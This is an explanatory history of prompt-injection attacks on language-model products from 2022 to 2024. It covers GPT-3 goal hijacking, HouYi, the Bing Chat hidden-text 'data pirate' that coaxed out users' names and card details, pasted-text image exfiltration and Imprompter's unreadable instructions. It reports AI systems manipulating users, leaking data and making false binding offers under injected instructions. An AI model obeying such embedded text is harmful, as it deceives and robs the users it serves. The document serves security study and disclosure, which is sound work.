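# Prompt-injection attacks that needed the user's help, 2022 to 2024, and the zero-click attacks that followed

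## What prompt injection is and how to measure what the user does

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. An attacker gets text to the model, which follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction from the software's developer or user. The name dates from 2022, when attackers usually typed directly into a simple chatbot. Companies have since connected their assistants to the web, mailboxes, cloud storage and household appliances, so a successful injection can now reach whatever the assistant can. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack that opened the windows of a flat using a calendar invitation and a few ordinary remarks from the resident to Google's assistant.

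Most attacks that researchers demonstrated before 2025 needed the victim to open a page, paste a passage, ask about a document or click a link. Each of these actions is a user step, and the attack can fail at any of them, so the danger depends heavily on how many steps remain and how unusual they are.

### One stream of text

When someone asks an assistant a question, the software assembles a context window, which is all the text the model receives. System instructions from the developer come first, and users seldom see them. The conversation so far and the new request follow, along with any outside material the task needs, such as a web page, an email or a file. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Markers in the stream assign each part a role,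 such as system, user or tool output, and developers train models to rank the roles by authority. The model should use a fetched web page as information for its answer, but should not follow instructions in it.

In practice, the markers have less influence on how a model treats text than developers intend. Ye and colleagues built role probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigns to each piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They ran a short conversation about gardening through one of OpenAI's open models. For the passages containing the model's reasoning, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the model treated them as its own reasoning. The figure was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation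 wrapped in the markers for user text, so the style of the passages had overridden their label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI system send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website carelessly inserts whatever a visitor types in a form directly into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or alter the entire database. In both attacks, the system treats something that should have been data as an instruction.

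Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison between them dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. A database engine treats commands and data differently. Programmers can therefore use parameterised queries to keep a visitor's entry separate from the command, so that the engine never interprets the entry as a command. A language model has no such division, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as good practice has eliminated SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that an outsider with few privileges tricks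 into acting for him. On this view, designers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what the model can do when it does.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) trace SQL injection and prompt injection to the same cause, a failure to separate instructions from input, but find that the two attacks differ in almost every other way. SQL injection gives the same result every time, and its damage mostly stays within the database. A prompt injection can fail on one run and succeed on the next, can arrive in an image or a sound recording as well as in text, and can do damage wherever the application has permissions.

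### Whose text reaches the model

In direct injection the attacker types the text into the system, while in indirect injection the attacker puts it in a page, email, file or other content that someone else's assistant reads. The user is then the victim rather than the attacker. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve the application, and the model may comply. Brodt and colleagues point out that a single piece of poisoned content can compromise every user whose application fetches it.

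How readily an assistant fetches such content depends on its design. Many assistants use retrieval, an automatic search that adds relevant documents to the context window without the user naming them. A connector lets the assistant read or act in another service, such as mail or cloud storage. An agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, with little or no supervision. Nassi and colleagues describe Google's Gemini assistant as combining all three. Its central model plans and calls on specialised agents for mail, calendar, files and home appliances, then receives their output in its context. A meeting title, which a stranger may have written, can therefore enter the context of a model that also controls the heating.

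### Five stages of an attack

An invented example shows the user's role in an attack. Maria keeps the accounts of a building firm, and her AI assistant is connected to her mailbox. An attacker sends her an email that looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains an instruction for the assistant to find recent invoices and send their contents to the attacker.

The attack begins with delivery. An email normally arrives without any help from Maria, though a strict filter might hold it until she releases it. In other channels, whether she has to help depends on the settings. Google Calendar, for instance, can show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email.

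Next, something must make the assistant read the email. Maria may open it and ask for a summary. She may ask about supplier prices without thinking of the newsletter, and retrieval may add it to the context window. If the assistant sorts all incoming mail automatically, she doesn't have to do anything.

In the third stage, the model has to follow the injected instruction, and whether it does is partly a matter of chance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, advantages that a real attacker often lacks, but most of the scenarios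 also required them to hide the attack from the user. In a newer benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed rules did. The two tests differ too much for the gap between their results to measure progress. Even the lowest of these rates is useful to an attacker, since 200 independent attempts at 0.5% each would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Maria usually does nothing at this stage, but an injected instruction can also stay inactive until she says something more. In the demonstrations by Nassi and colleagues, a "thank you" was enough to trigger it.

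The harmful action comes next. Maria's assistant searches the mailbox and copies figures from the invoices. A vendor can add a user step here by requiring her approval, and Google told Nassi and colleagues that it had strengthened such confirmations for sensitive actions. Some attacks do all their damage at this point. In one of the competition's scenarios, the user asks for urgent emails, and a marketing message causes the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack sends no data out and the summary looks normal, but the user misses the deadline.

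The remaining step in the attack on Maria's invoices is exfiltration, which means getting the data out. The assistant might show her a link with the figures in its address, which would send them only if she clicks. But many chat windows have loaded images automatically. An image's address can also contain the figures, and the window requests the image as soon as the answer appears. Vendors can block that route with a content security policy, a list of the web domains from which a page may load images and other material. If the assistant can send email by itself, the attacker may not need a link or an image.

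An attack needs no user steps only if every stage it uses runs without any action by Maria. The thief gains little from automatic reading if she must still click a link at the end, and nothing from automatic image loading if she never has the assistant read the newsletter. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks differently, into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and the final objective. Their scheme suits attacks that persist and spread, as conventional malware does. It is too coarse at the beginning for measuring user steps, because initial access covers both delivery and reading, from the attacker's first move to the text's arrival in the context window, and much of what victims do happens during that stage.

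### Where "zero-click" comes from

The term zero-click was used for phone spyware before prompt injection existed. The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, a program that takes control of a phone. In attacks that came to light in 2016, targets received text messages with a link, and the attack worked only if they followed it. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, contrast this one-click technique with a later one that used Apple's iMessage. The phone began to process an incoming image file before it displayed the message, and a file posing as an animated picture exploited a flaw in the software that decoded it, without the target doing or seeing anything.

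O’Cearbhaill and Marczak (2022), in *Exploit Archaeology*, strictly define a remote zero-click attack as one that lets a distant attacker run arbitrary code on a device without any interaction from its user. The earliest mention they found of such attacks on phones is in a 2010 NSO proposal, and the earliest Pegasus case they observed dates from July 2017. They also found that customers went back to links when zero-click attacks stopped working. One person was hit by repeated zero-click attacks until a software update, after which the operator switched to text messages. Links also stayed in the message history, where victims and investigators could find them (Citizen Lab, *The Great iPwn*, 2020). The 2019 attack through missed WhatsApp calls, which targeted at least 1,400 phones, left far less to notice.

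Product features could also remove the need for a click. Older phones supported WAP Push, a kind of message that could make the phone open a web address by itself. An attacker with a working one-click browser exploit could send such a message instead of relying on the user to click, and O’Cearbhaill and Marczak note that this took no additional exploit. Automatic image loading removes the need for a click in an attack on an assistant in much the same way.

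The borrowed term "zero-click" fits prompt injection less well in other respects. A prompt injection usually gives the attacker the assistant's permissions, which may be wide or narrow, but does not give full control of a device. Phones also process messages all day, while many assistants read nothing until someone asks them a question. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, led to a dispute in 2025 over whether an attack that relies on such a question counts as zero-click.

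### Two ways of scoring the user's part

Vendors commonly rate the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). One component, User Interaction, records whether anyone other than the attacker must take part, and the score is highest when nobody must. Version 3.1 has only two values for it, None and Required. *User Interaction*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, defines Required as meaning that a user has to "take some action" first. An attack that needs the user to read their mail as usual therefore gets the same value as one that needs them to type a password into a fraudulent page.

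FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification from the non-profit that owns the standard, splits Required into Passive and Active. Passive interaction is limited and "involuntary", as when someone visits a website that an attacker has altered. Active interaction is specific and conscious, such as importing a file in a particular way or accepting a security warning. FIRST also directs assessors to assume whatever configuration the attack requires. If Maria's assistant sorts incoming mail only because she switched that option on, the rating is still None, even if few other customers have switched it on.

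Nassi and colleagues devised a scale with assistants in mind. An attack scores 3 if it needs no interaction, 2 for a standard interaction such as asking about recent emails or upcoming meetings, 1 for a less frequent one such as asking for recent documents, and 0 for extensive interaction, where the victim must for instance supply information. Applied to Maria, the definitions give roughly these ratings:

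| What Maria does | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Nassi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the assistant sorts her mail by itself | None | None | 3 |
| Asks for a summary of today's mail | Required | Passive | 2 |
| Asks for her recent shared documents | Required | Passive, arguably Active | 1 |
| Types her password into a page the assistant linked to | Required | Active | 0 |

A single click on a link or an approval button has no obvious place on the four-level scale. Under CVSS 4.0, clicking the approval button clearly counts as Active user interaction.

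The four-level score is one of six factors that Nassi and colleagues average to estimate how likely an attack is. The others are equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher numbers favouring the attacker. Nearly all their attacks on Gemini score 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3 on these, plus 2 for user interaction. The average is 15/6, or 2.5, just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". Removing the user step would raise it only to 2.67, in the same category, so needing an everyday request barely reduces the estimated likelihood. Requiring a less frequent request would lower the average to 2.33, which counts only as "likely". Nassi and colleagues call their attacks "1/2-click" for a similar reason, since people check their mail and meetings several times a day.

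That is a reasonable estimate for someone who consults an assistant every morning and a poor one for someone who rarely opens it. Neither scale identifies the stage at which the user acts, and neither counts the steps. A rating is therefore no substitute for a plain description of what the victim did, and each case from 2022 onwards comes with four facts:

- the user steps, and the stage of the attack at which they fall;
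- the reach, meaning whom the attacker could target, from the visitors of one web page to anyone with an email address;
- the damage that researchers or attackers actually showed, as distinct from what they thought possible;
- the vendor's fix, if there was one, and whether it closed the route or put a user step back.

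## 2022 and 2023: attackers who typed into the chatbot themselves

The earliest documented attacks were direct injections, in which the attacker was also the user and needed no help from a victim. With one exception, they did little harm to anyone but the company running the application.

### How the flaw became public

Preamble, a small American AI security company, found the flaw while testing GPT-3, the OpenAI model that many developers were then building products on. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for mitigation on 19 May, but did not disclose the flaw publicly until September.

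In *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), Preamble's chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, argues that OpenAI made prompt injection possible in January 2022 by releasing models trained to follow instructions. Earlier models only continued the text they received, so an attacker had no instructions to override.

Preamble also funded the first research paper on the subject, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), which appeared in early September. It describes 40 handwritten injections that told a model to drop its task and give an item a false label. The paper's evidence on GPT-3 is a single screenshot, in which the model rated the false label nearly 14 percentage points more likely than the true one. For three older models that fill in a missing word, it reports an "injection accuracy" of 42.5%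 (BERT) and 67.5% (RoBERTa and ALBERT). Annotators checked whether the answer had changed in meaning, which is a weaker test than whether the model had obeyed, because these models may change their answers just because the surrounding words are different. The paper is therefore good evidence that the flaw existed, but not of how often an attack would work.

Few people noticed until Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter around 11 September. He told GPT-3 to translate English into French, then gave it a sentence containing an instruction to produce a taunt instead. GPT-3 produced the taunt, even after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

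The next day, Simon Willison, a British programmer, named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He traced it to the way developers used GPT-3, joining a fixed instruction and the user's text into one string. He hoped for an interface that would keep the two apart, as parameterised queries do for databases, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models. Goodside proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks in a fixed format, but another programmer soon got past this defence. Some people suggested using a second model to detect injections, but the injected text could also tell the detector to report nothing.

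Several people have a claim to the discovery. Willison later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining "prompt injection" on 13 May 2022, four months before his own post. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Preamble's Jon Cefalu with the first report to OpenAI and Goodside with the public release, although the paper by Branch and colleagues came out a few days before Goodside's posts. Cefalu released his correspondence with OpenAI later that month. In a comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2022), he said he did so because of the news coverage and because people had begun to use the attack on a real product.

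### Measuring the attack on GPT-3

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, were the first to measure systematically how often direct injection worked on GPT-3. They took 35 instructions from OpenAI's page of example applications, such as one for correcting grammar, and put attack text where the user's input would go. They distinguished goal hijacking, where the attacker wants the model to abandon its task and print a sentence of his choice, from prompt leaking, where he wants it to reveal the developer's instructions.

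Goal hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts when the target sentence expressed hatred of humans, and in 70% when it was harmless. The success rate was 43.6% without any separator between the application's text and the attacker's order, 58.6% with a row of ten separator characters, and 56.4% with a row of 20. Prompt leaking was harder. A plain request to print the instructions worked in only 2.9% of attempts, but presenting it as an editing task raised the rate to 23.6%.

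The newest and most capable of the five GPT-3 versions was also the easiest to hijack. Its hijacking rate was 58.6%, compared with 30.5% for its predecessor and 13.8% for the smallest model. This fits McHugh's argument, since a model that is better at following instructions will also be better at following an attacker's, but it doesn't prove it, because the versions also differed in size and training. Later models have not simply continued the trend. The most resistant model in the 2026 competition run by Dziemian and colleagues withstood nearly every attempt.

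Perez and Ribeiro tested their attacks on a model given only instructions, not on finished products. A real application may shorten the user's text, rephrase it or reject an answer in the wrong format, and any of these can stop an attack that works on the model alone.

### HouYi: 31 of 36 applications

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) started from the difference between a model and a product in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*. They first tried the known tricks on ten commercial applications and counted partial success on only two. Even that count was generous, because both were chatbots that had answered a general question, as chatbots are meant to do.

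They found three reasons for the failures. Many applications treated the user's text as material to analyse, so they commented on any instructions in it instead of following them. Others accepted or displayed only text in a certain format. A third group worked in several steps with time limits, and the hijacked answer arrived too late to appear. One application that weighed up decisions for its users combined several of these obstacles. It first rephrased each decision, which removed the attacker's punctuation, and then listed the pros and cons of what remained.

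Liu and colleagues designed an automated attack, HouYi, to get round these obstacles without any inside knowledge of the application. It proceeds in a loop:

1. HouYi feeds the application example questions from its documentation. A language model studies the answers and infers what the application is for and what format it expects.
2. It writes an input in three parts. The first resembles a normal request, so that the application behaves as usual. The second persuades the model that the original task is over. The third contains the attacker's own request, worded to fit the expected format and length.
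3. A language model judges the response. If the attack failed, HouYi changes the first two parts and tries again. If it succeeded, HouYi keeps them and moves on to another malicious request.

The attack depends mostly on the second part. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of marking the break: special characters, a switch to another language, and a sentence that ends the original task naturally. The closing sentence was the most effective and special characters alone the least, but switching languages worked on one application where the other two failed. HouYi also got past all six defences they tested, including warnings in the instructions, tags around the user's text and a separate model as a checker.

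Of 36 applications, 31 (86.1%) carried out at least one of five malicious requests. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, a note-taking service with more than 20 million users. Three of the five applications that did not carry out any of the requests used specialised models rather than general-purpose ones. The other two processed text in ways that disrupted the attack. One reworked the model's output extensively before displaying it, and the other combined the language model with a text-to-speech model.

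The damage was modest. HouYi extracted instructions from 13 applications. Liu and colleagues marked this test as not applicable to the other 18, some of which had no conventional instructions to reveal. Writesonic, a writing assistant, instructed its model to favour the company and always present its products as the best choice. Liu and colleagues used the extracted instructions to build an imitation of Writesonic that gave similar answers to their test questions.

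The other harm was that attackers could use a model at the operator's expense. For Parea, a free tool that improves users' prompts, they estimated a loss of $259.20 a day, assuming that an attacker ran it around the clock at 90,000 tokens a minute. They also warned of losses in the millions of dollars. At $259.20 a day per application, attackers would have to use all 31 applications nonstop for about eight months to cost the operators $2 million.

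### Bing's secret name and a one-dollar car

Two cases in 2023 made direct injection more widely known. Microsoft began releasing Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February. A day later Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to disclose its hidden instructions. The instructions called the chatbot Sydney, required it to identify itself as Bing Search and forbade it to disclose the name Sydney. Marvin von Hagen, another student, obtained the same text the next day by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Microsoft confirmed within a week that the instructions were genuine and said Sydney was an old internal code name.

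Neither student needed another user's help or reached another user's conversation. The damage was a leaked document and some embarrassment for Microsoft. The company soon limited conversations to five turns because long chats had produced threats and declarations of love, not because of the leak. When von Hagen later asked Bing Chat what it thought of him, it found his post about the leak through a web search and called him a threat. A search could evidently bring text from the web into a conversation, and researchers soon used that route for indirect injection.

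The second case took place in December 2023 on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, which used a chatbot built on ChatGPT to answer customers. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot to agree with anything a customer said and to describe each reply as a legally binding offer. He then asked to buy a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The chatbot agreed and called the offer binding, but Bakke never got the car. After he posted screenshots, other visitors made their own requests, and the dealer took the chatbot down.

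The chatbot could write that a sale was agreed but could not complete one. Injection is far more dangerous when it can trigger a payment. In late 2024, a contestant persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to release the prize money it was meant to protect.

### Why the reach was so small

Direct injection avoids the delivery and exfiltration that the attack on Maria's invoices required. The attacker types the text into his own session, and the answer appears on his own screen. He can see at once whether an attempt has failed and adjust the next one, a process that HouYi automated. But his session normally contains only his own data and the developer's instructions, so he can take little. The attack usually harms the operator, through ridicule, leaked instructions or a larger bill.

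Willison said in Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) that an injection probably doesn't matter much if only the person using the tool sees its output. In his 2026 account for Preamble, McHugh recalls that the models of 2022 had no tools, memory or internet access, and judges that the flaw posed no critical threat to customers at the time.

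Under CVSS, every direct injection described here gets the most serious value for user interaction, because no user other than the attacker has to act. By that measure alone, the one-dollar car ranks above an attack that steals a mailbox after its owner asks for a summary. CVSS corrects for this by rating damage separately, but the absence of a user step by itself indicates almost nothing about how dangerous an attack is.

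### The bot that answered strangers

Remoteli.io, a website that collects remote job ads, ran a Twitter bot built on GPT-3. The bot posted short, cheerful replies to tweets that mentioned remote work. On 15 September 2022, three days after Willison's post, Twitter users found that they could tell the bot what to write by adding instructions to a tweet that mentioned remote work.

The bot obeyed in public, under the company's name. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it threatened users, took responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and called members of Congress serial killers, among other things. It also revealed its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and to write as "we". Ars Technica reported that the bot shut down after hundreds of people tried the trick.

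This case falls between direct and indirect injection. The attackers typed the text themselves, but they posted it publicly on Twitter, where someone else's bot was set to read such posts. The bot's reply was the harmful action, and because the reply was public, the attackers could read the leaked instructions without a separate exfiltration channel. In the strict sense, this was a zero-click attack, because each stage ran without the owner. The owner had switched the bot on, but that was configuration, like Maria's automatic mail sorting, and not a step in the attack.

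The Remoteli.io attack took place nearly three years before EchoLeak, so it is hard to describe the history of prompt injection as steady progress from many clicks to none. The attack was possible because the bot read strangers' text and acted on it without supervision, which few products did in 2022. Most chatbots responded only when a user typed. To reach that user, attackers had to get them to open a page or ask a question, so the first recorded attacks that needed the user's help were the indirect injections of 2023. The potential damage grew at the same time. An attack on Remoteli.io's bot could harm its owner's reputation and reveal a short set of instructions, whereas an attack on an assistant connected to a mailbox could expose the user's mail.

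## Early 2023: web pages that instructed Bing Chat

Bing Chat could read its web search results and the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and made the first systematic study of what an attacker could do with it.

### What ran on the live Bing Chat

Some of the study's most alarming results come from applications the researchers built themselves. They connected OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, to a chat program with simple versions of web search, email, an address book and a memory. These tools returned prepared content and could not reach any real website or mailbox. The researchers had designed the applications before Bing Chat existed, guessing at what companies would soon sell.

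The researchers gained access to Bing Chat only after releasing the first version of their paper, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Their first demonstration on Bing Chat was online by 1 March 2023, when Willison (2023) linked to it. For the tests in the paper, they used Edge's sidebar, where Bing Chat could answer questions about the open page. They hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computers so that no other user's chatbot could find them. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types.

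| System | What the injected text made it do |
|---|---|
| Live Bing Chat, with the page open in Edge | Ask for the user's name and offer a link containing it; announce a fake gift card and urge the user to "verify" an account; put malicious links in answers; summarise sources wrongly; avoid the New York Times; deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize; advertise covertly; stall, or search for garbled words |
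| The researchers' mock applications | Ask for the user's name; forward the injection to everyone in the address book; fetch new orders from the attacker's server; save the injection to memory and fall under its control again in a later session; follow a short hidden note in an encyclopedia article to a longer one |
| GitHub Copilot | Suggest altered code, but much less reliably inside larger programs |

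Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates because they thought this would be too complex to do well in live conversations. They report that their injections often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attack took. The tests therefore show that these attacks were possible in early 2023, but not how often they would have worked.

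Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page. Microsoft had evidently built its filter to catch direct injection but not injection through web pages.

### The data pirate

In the best-known demonstration, the researchers put a paragraph on a web page in letters of size zero, so a visitor saw nothing unusual. The hidden text instructed Bing Chat that the normal assistant was out of service and that its replacement was to secretly find out the user's name, then offer a link with the name disguised in its address. Bing Chat also talked like a pirate, which served only to make the takeover obvious.

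The attack needed five actions from the victim:

1. Allow Bing Chat to read open pages, which Microsoft had made optional.
2. Open the page with the hidden text.
3. Start a conversation in the sidebar while the page was open.
4. Tell the chatbot their name.
5. Follow the link, which sent the name to the attacker's server.

The first is a setting that a user changes once, so it counts as configuration. The other four are user steps, at delivery, reading, the harmful action and exfiltration. Only the stage in which the model followed the injected instruction ran without the victim. The attack scores 0 on the four-level scale of Nassi and colleagues because the victim has to supply the information.

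Steps two and three did not require the user to ask about the page or the attacker to own it. Greshake told Vice that Bing took in some content from the current tab when the sidebar conversation began, and a comment on someone else's site could carry the attacker's text.

The chatbot also did much of the persuading by itself. The hidden text instructed it to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not suggest a topic or a technique. In one test, a researcher playing the victim asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about his plans, his work and, after he said he was a journalist, whether he wrote under his real name. When he gave a name, it offered him a link to an exclusive online community. If the user withheld his name at first, the chatbot could ask again later.

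In another version, Bing Chat posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and tried to get the user's credit card details. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) reported that the user only had to visit the page for the pitch to appear. But the attack also depended on the setting and the sidebar conversation, and the victim still had to type in a card number for the theft to succeed.

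An attacker could have reached anyone who had switched the feature on and opened a poisoned page. The researchers played the victims themselves, so nobody lost real data. Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge, promised to protect customers and advised them to be careful with personal information. Around that time it also blocked Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's hosting service, where the researchers had published their demonstration, but an attacker could use another host. A month later Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no silver bullet".

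The weakness later appeared in a released product from another company, OpenAI's ChatGPT. In May 2026, The Hacker News reported on ChatGPhish, an attack found by the security company Permiso. In Permiso's demonstration, the victim opened a page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it, and the summary contained the attacker's live links and images. According to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures*, OpenAI had marked the first report "Not Reproducible" and apparently had no fix yet.

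### Four ways to deliver the text

Greshake and colleagues sort the ways of getting an injection to a model into four groups, including passive, active and user-driven delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker puts the text where the model will retrieve it through a search or read it in an open browser tab, such as a website promoted in search results, a social media post or a public code library. In active delivery, the attacker sends it to the model, typically by email. In user-driven delivery, the attacker gets victims to enter it themselves, either by tampering with text they copy or by daring them to try a prompt in a language they cannot read.

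The fourth group, hidden injection, covers ways to conceal the injected text. An attacker can put it in an image, encode it, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. These techniques supplement the other three routes, because the hidden text still has to reach the model.

Active delivery can work without any action by the user. The paper's examples include spam filters that read every message and assistants that read mail, have access to personal data and send replies. Greshake and colleagues expected some of these attacks to involve no human at all. The idea of a zero-click prompt injection through email was therefore published two years before EchoLeak.

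They had not demonstrated one on a real product. In their mail test, the injection copied itself to the victim's contacts, but the test used a mock application whose mail tool ran at the user's request. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant in which other researchers later found the EchoLeak vulnerability.

In April 2023, *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) described the same danger in a prototype voice assistant that the developer Justin Alvey had built to search and answer his email. By default, nothing would have stopped the assistant from obeying a message that told it to forward interesting emails to a stranger and delete the evidence. But it acted on spoken requests, so an attack could not have worked until Alvey asked about his mail.

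### Hidden text on public pages

Greshake and colleagues kept their injections out of public search results to avoid affecting other people, so they could not test passive delivery through Bing's live search. Two computer science professors tested it harmlessly on their own web pages.

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton added a line in white text to his online biography, asking Bing to include the word "cow". He told MIT Technology Review that he later got a biography that listed his awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". His Princeton page still contained the request in July 2024, by then addressed to chatbots in general. Mark Riedl used white text to ask Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Willison reports that Bing began to describe him as one. The effect had worn off by the following year.

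These pranks required far less of the user than the data pirate attack did. The user only had to ask about Narayanan or Riedl, without opening either man's page or changing a setting. The only harm was an absurd sentence in the answer, but Willison could easily imagine a shop using hidden text to make assistants recommend its product over a competitor's.

The absurdity also made the results easier to interpret, because a chatbot is unlikely to mention cows in a computer scientist's biography by chance. Praise is harder to attribute, since it could have many causes. In 2024 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose put flattering white text and coded instructions on his website because chatbots had been describing him as a threat. They began to praise him within days, but he could not rule out coincidence, The Decoder reports. Roose also added a false claim that would be easy to recognize,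 that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon.

In his essay *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Greshake describes how Bing found the Vice article about his attack and began to imitate the attack. He stresses that the article contained no injection. However, it quotes part of the hidden text word for word, and Bing may have followed the quotation. If so, live search delivered a working injection that nobody intended.

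### Text that the victim pastes

An attack can work on a chatbot that cannot read the web if the user delivers the attacker's text. According to *ChatGPT Plugins*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, the software engineer Roman Samoilenko worked out such an attack on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Samoilenko describes it in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. A user copies a passage from the attacker's website, and a script on the page adds an instruction to the copied text. The user pastes everything into ChatGPT and sends it. The model then adds an invisible image to its answer, and data from the conversation leaks when the image loads automatically.

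The victim opens a page, copies text from it, pastes the text into ChatGPT and sends it. After that, the attack works without the victim answering a question or following a link. The instruction could also tell ChatGPT to add such an image to every later answer, so that each new message leaked. In Samoilenko's tests, the attack sent out code that ChatGPT had just corrected and questions that he asked afterwards.

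He reported that the attack sometimes failed for no obvious reason, but he gave no success rate. The topic of the conversation, the position of the instruction in the text and the wording of the user's next message all affected the result. Recent messages and code were easy to steal, but passwords and access keys were very difficult. When ChatGPT was slow, the user might see the long image address appear piece by piece.

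Samoilenko agreed that users are responsible for checking what they paste, but thought the trick was so easy that OpenAI should also stop ChatGPT from displaying images in this way. OpenAI began to mitigate the problem in December 2023, according to an update by Willison (2023), about eight months after the attack became public.

### Imprompter: an instruction nobody can read

Samoilenko's instruction is in plain English, so anyone who looks at the pasted text can spot it. *Imprompter* (Fu et al., 2024) describes a way to make such an instruction unreadable to people. The method starts with an ordinary instruction to extract information from the conversation and put it in a web address. An algorithm then replaces pieces of the instruction, searching for changes that make the desired output more probable across a set of sample conversations. The result looks like a jumble of symbols and fragments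 of several languages, but the model still acts on it.

The search needs access to a model's internal values, which companies do not release for many commercial products. Fu and colleagues therefore ran it on openly available models from Mistral, a French company, and from the Chinese developers of ChatGLM. Most searches took less than 24 hours. The researchers then tried the best results on the companies' own chatbots, Le Chat and ChatGLM, using automatic image loading to get the data out.

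| Chatbot and target | Conversations | Answers with a working image command | Extracted items that were correct | Personal details obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, keywords | 98 | 84.7% | 70.1% | – |
| ChatGLM, keywords | 98 | 99.0% | 62.5% | – |
| Le Chat, personal details | 25 | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| ChatGLM, personal details | 25 | 92.0% | 34.7% | 63.0% |

The last two columns count only answers with a well-formed command. The conversations in the personal-details test concerned matters such as job and visa applications. They contained 7.4 personal details on average, so the attack on Le Chat typically obtained about three of them. The jumbled instruction was harder to recognise than one in plain English and also more reliable, since the plain English version produced a working command in only 44% of the same conversations.

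The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80% for Le Chat. That is closer to the share of correct items in the test on the openly available model (79.8%) than to the result on the product itself (70.4%). Neither figure is the chance that an attack succeeds. All the rates also assume that the victim has already pasted the text, which a script did in these tests.

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the flaw on 9 September 2024. The company rated it medium severity and stopped Le Chat from displaying external images four days later. This blocked that route for leaking data but did not make the model better at recognising injections. Fu and colleagues first contacted ChatGLM's developers on 18 September and had to try several channels. The developers had only just begun work on a fix when the paper appeared in October.

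### Were the demonstrations contrived?

One objection to these tests is that every attack depended on a cooperative victim, and the researchers or their software played that part. The data pirate attack required the user to complete four steps. If half of the users who reached each step completed it, only one in 16 would give up their name. None of the tests measured what proportion of real users would.

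The usual reply is that every step the user took was ordinary use of the product. That is plainly true of the hidden-text tests, where the user only asked a question, and of Samoilenko's attack, since people often copy passages from web pages into chatbots. It is also true of the user's first two steps in the data pirate attack, because Microsoft offered the sidebar for reading pages and chatting about them.

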